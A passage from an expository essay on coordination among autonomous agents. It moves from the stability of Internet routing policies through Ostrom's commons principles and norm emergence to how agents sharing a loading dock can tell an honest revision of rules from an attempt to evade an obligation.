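Their proof shows how a collection of routing policies can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has many true-or-false statements and many conditions, each requiring at least one of three things, such as "statement 4 is true" or "statement 9 is false". A pair of networks with two stable outcomes can represent a statement, with one outcome for true and the other for false. Each condition becomes a group of networks like Bad Gadget, which settles only if at least one of its three requirements holds. The whole collection can therefore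 settle only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for stable routing would also be a fast test for all puzzles of this type, which researchers have sought for decades without success.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real sets of policies may be easy to check. Griffin and colleagues also identified a pattern they call a dispute wheel, a ring of networks in which each prefers a route through the next network over a route of its own. If there is no dispute wheel, the networks have exactly one stable outcome and always reach it, whatever order they act in. This remains true after any number of links fail.

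Some sets of policies contain a dispute wheel and still settle, so a program that rejected every set that contained one would reject some harmless policies. It would also need every network's preferences, which many operators consider confidential.

### Limits that guarantee a stable outcome

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, avoided the search altogether by limiting the policies that each network may adopt. They started from the networks' contracts. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the Internet. Two peers carry traffic between their respective customers without charge. The limits are:

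- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- It tells its providers and peers only about its own destinations and those it reaches through customers. It tells its customers about everything.
- No network is its own provider, even indirectly. If A is a provider of B and B of C, then C cannot be a provider of A.

Within these limits, a network may rank the routes through its customers as it likes, and may do the same with the routes through its peers and providers. Gao and Rexford prove that the networks then settle on stable routes from any starting point and in any order of events, so long as every network keeps reconsidering its choice. The networks also settle if links or whole networks disappear.

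The proof follows the contracts up from the destination and then back down:

1. Begin with the network that owns the destination, then take its providers, their providers and so on. Each network on the way up picks its best customer route, if it has one. Its customers have already made their choices, and it will never give up a customer route for one through a peer or provider, so its choice is final.
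2. The remaining networks have no customer route. Take them from the top down. Each picks among the routes its peers and providers offer. The peers offer only customer routes, which the first step has fixed, and each provider has already had its turn. These choices are final too.

Bad Gadget cannot arise under these limits. Suppose the destination belongs to a customer of all three networks, so every direct link is a customer route. Network 3 may prefer the route through network 2 only if 2 is also its customer. For the same reason, 1 would have to be a customer of 2, and 3 a customer of 1. Each network would then indirectly be its own provider, which the third limit forbids.

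A single network that breaks the limits can bring the oscillation back. In one of Gao and Rexford's examples, three networks are again in a ring, and only network 3 breaks the limits, by preferring a route through its provider to one through its customer. All three networks then keep switching routes.

The networks can check the third limit without revealing their policies. Gao and Rexford suggest a registry that records only which networks are customers of which others. In the spring of 2001 the Internet had an estimated 11,500 networks and 30,000 links, few enough for a program to look for loops every time a network changed provider. The registry would be a coordinator in the sense used here. It could report a loop to the networks in it, but they would have to remove it themselves.

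### Why networks mostly accept the limits

Nobody can force a network to prefer its customers' routes, but doing so is usually profitable, because customers pay the network for traffic, whereas sending traffic through a provider adds to the network's bill. The second limit also makes financial sense, since a network that announced one provider's routes to another would carry traffic between them without being paid. The third limit follows from how networks choose providers. A city network usually buys from a regional network, and a regional network from a national one, so a national network is unlikely to buy from the city network.

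According to Gao and Rexford, the limits match what service providers already did, which might explain why no such oscillation had occurred on the Internet. Unlike the theorem, this explanation is only a conjecture. Networks keep their policies private, and Griffin and colleagues noted in 2002 that nobody knew whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability engineers had observed.

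Real policies also do not always fit the limits. Mazloum, Buob and colleagues (2014), in *Violation of Interdomain Routing Assumptions*, compared common assumptions about routing with the routes that networks actually chose, and found the assumptions too simple. Network operators have told researchers that departures from the limits are exceptions. These exceptions do not always cause instability, because the limits are sufficient for stability but not necessary. Griffin and colleagues point out that one company may own several networks, and a limit that makes commercial sense between independent firms may make none between two parts of the same firm.

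The same ring could form at the dock. Suppose R, F and a third firm, G, can each send a lorry or put their pallets on a neighbour's. R would rather use G's lorry, G would rather use F's, and F would rather use R's, but each only if the other firm's lorry is going anyway. If their agents keep revising their plans, they will never settle. A rule that a firm may use only the lorry of a firm earlier in the alphabet would end this. F would send its own lorry, G would use F's, and R would send its own because G's was not going.

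F has no reason to accept the alphabetical rule, since it would always have to send a lorry. The network limits work better because each network profits from following them. The firms could imitate this by having G pay F for the space. If G paid more than F would have saved by riding with R, F would have a reason to send the lorry.

### Shared resources that their users govern

The limits on routing work even if the networks never meet to adopt them. Users of a shared resource can also design rules together. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation channels, forests and pastures whose users had done this, in some cases for centuries.

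One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best sites. They listed and named the fishing sites and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that every boat got its turn at the good sites. The system needed little policing because a fisher had every reason to use a good site on his day, and would notice at once if someone else was there.

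Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and in 1990 she set out eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

| Principle | What it could mean at the dock |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the firms entitled to use the bay |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Slots based on how fast the dock unloads |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Every firm votes on amendments |
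| Monitors who are users or answer to them | The firms choose who reads the gate records |
| Sanctions that begin small | A warning, then the loss of a slot |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A dispatcher who rules within minutes |
| Outside authorities let users organise | The port does not overrule the firms' rules |
| Several layers for larger systems | Each dock has its own rules within those of the port |

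She also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, such as who fishes where. Collective-choice rules govern how users change the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern who may take part and how the collective-choice rules can change. Each level changes more slowly than the one below it. There can still be further rules for changing these rules, but in daily life people rarely need to go beyond the second or third level.

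The seventh principle limits what her cases prove about managing without a governor. The fishers and farmers had a state above them, which usually left them alone but could have intervened. R and F are in much the same position if the law will hold them to a written agreement. Their position is weaker if their agents act across borders for owners nobody can trace.

Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis translated six of the eight principles into logic for software agents, using the event calculus, a notation for working out what is true after a series of events. At the dock, one statement might be that a valid vote for rotation starts rotation and ends "perishable goods first". Others would define a valid vote, for instance as one in which only members take part. A program can then calculate from the record of events who is a member, who may vote and which rule is in force at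 any time. A change of rule becomes another event in the record, and a vote by an outsider has no effect.

In their simulations, institutions that used more of the principles were more likely to keep their members and sustain their resource. But simulated agents break rules only in ways their programmers provide for, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that look for gaps in the rules.

### Norms that agents propose or pick up

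In most of this research, a designer still writes the options that agents vote on. Andreasa Morris-Martin, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget have worked on systems in which agents ask for a new or revised norm while the system is running, so that the norms can draw on what the agents learn. For example, F might find that its lorries wait behind half-empty ones every Friday, a problem no designer foresaw, and propose that part loads go last on Fridays. Somebody still has to check the proposal against the existing norms, because F may not know which of them it would contradict.

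A norm can also appear without a proposal. In *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024) distinguish norms imposed by an authority from norms that emerge through repeated interactions. An emergent norm exists once a large share of the group follows it consistently and expects others to do the same. It may later fade or change as conditions change. According to the review, norms spread faster in groups where few steps separate any two members, and occasional contacts carry norms between separate circles.

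Suppose drivers at the dock get into the habit of waving food lorries through. After a few months F's agent relies on this, though nobody has agreed to it. Such a norm adapts easily, but it has no text for a program to compare with other norms and no procedure for amending it. R's program might not detect the norm until R's driver becomes the first to break it.

Agents built on language models can form such habits too. In an experiment that Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published in 2025, pairs of agents repeatedly chose names from a list and earned points when their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole groups came to use a single name. A small number of agents that always chose a different name could sometimes get the rest to switch to it. A firm that ran enough of the agents at a port could spread a habit that suited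 it in the same way, without proposing it or winning a vote.

The agents in *CoopEval* chose their contracts by voting, which favours a firm that controls several agents. In a group of ten, a firm that controls four needs only two more votes for a majority. Giving each principal one vote would prevent this, if the agents can tell whom each of the others works for.

### Belonging to several rule systems

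R may be subject to the rules of the dock, the retailer's supply chain and a trade association, each of which has its own members and its own way of changing its rules. Singh left conflicts between such bodies unsolved. These conflicts become harder to avoid once agents can amend the rules, because an amendment can make a consistent set of rules inconsistent.

Suppose the firms at the dock adopt a rule that every lorry must leave the bay after an hour if another is waiting. The next day, the members of the supply chain vote that nobody may interrupt the unloading of chilled goods. Both rules are sensible and validly adopted, but R, with two hours of chilled goods to unload, can't comply with both when another lorry is waiting. R may be the only agent that belongs to both groups, so it should test every proposed amendment against the rules of its other groups before the vote, when it can still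 object.

Each body could add a clause about which rules prevail, but the two clauses have to agree. If each body gives priority to its own rules, the conflict remains, and if each defers to the other's, R is sent back and forth without finding a rule to follow. Lawyers call the second problem *renvoi*, which arises when one country's rules refer a case to the law of another country, whose rules refer it back. One remedy is to treat the reference as covering only the other side's ordinary rules, excluding its clause on which rules prevail. R would then follow the supply chain's rule on chilled goods without being referred back. But the two bodies must also agree on which of them makes the reference, since otherwise each would apply the other's rule.

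A single rulebook for everyone would remove such conflicts, but some agents would have to follow rules made by others who know less about their work. The firms in the supply chain, for example, know more about chilled goods than the other firms at the dock, and the food might spoil if they had to follow those firms' rules on everything. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, argue that large systems of agents need a plurality of norms and values, and that their design should include ways to contest decisions and revise procedures.

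An agent can also exploit its membership of several groups. R could join an association whose rules excuse it from leaving the bay, then present its refusal to leave as obedience to those rules. The firms at the dock can answer that F never agreed to the association's rules, so those rules do not cancel what R owes F.

### Revision or evasion

Agents need to change rules that no longer work, so other agents need a way to tell an honest revision from an attempt to escape an obligation. One test is whether everyone owed something under the old rule agreed to the change. Only someone with standing can release an agent from a promise, and this test extends that principle to rules.

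The test is clear in simple cases. If R deletes its customer's 40 pallets from its records, this is evasion, because the customer has not agreed. If R and F agree to replace "perishable goods first" with alternate days for future deliveries, they have revised the rule. But suppose R gave way last week in return for F's promise to give way this week. F cannot cancel R's turn by proposing a new rule on Monday morning, even if the new rule is fairer.

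A harder case arises if ten firms share the dock and F is the only food company. Lorries carrying chemicals often have to wait in the yard while F unloads, and one of them has leaked. The other nine firms vote to abolish the rule "perishable goods first", and F votes against. When F joined, it accepted that seven votes could change any rule.

F agreed to the procedure but not to this result. If agreement to the procedure were always enough, seven firms could pass a revision that gave them every slot at the dock. But if F had to agree to each change that affected it, it could delay the chemicals for as long as it liked, or demand a lot in return for its consent.

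It helps to separate what F is already owed from what it hopes to get. F relied on the old rule when it promised customers deliveries this week, and it may have earned turns by giving way to others. Its agreement to the voting procedure does not clearly cover these, so the nine firms should ask for its consent. F has no comparable claim to priority next year, so the firms can withdraw that priority by the agreed vote, after giving F enough notice to change its contracts.

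If the leak is too dangerous to leave until next week, the firms have good reason to move the chemicals at once, whatever F says. Under the test this is not a revision, because F has not agreed to lose this week's slots. That seems right, because the nine firms have broken an obligation, although for a good reason, and they owe F something for its late pallets. A test of consent can be used to identify whom a change has wronged, but not to decide whether the change was justified.

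Requiring consent can also allow changes that should be blocked. F might vote in favour only because the others threatened never to exchange slots with it again. Or all ten firms might agree to keep an eleventh out of the dock permanently, and nobody with a claim would have objected, because the firms owed the newcomer nothing under the old rules. Consent does not make the rules stable either. A network normally owes its neighbours no particular preference among routes, so it can change its preference without wronging anyone and still start an endless cycle of route changes.

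The others can apply the test only if they know what the old rule said, whom it protected and how each of them answered. An agent that can rewrite the rules may also be able to rewrite that history. The firms should therefore record each amendment as a new entry beside the old rule, with the names of those who accepted it, and each firm should keep its own copy.
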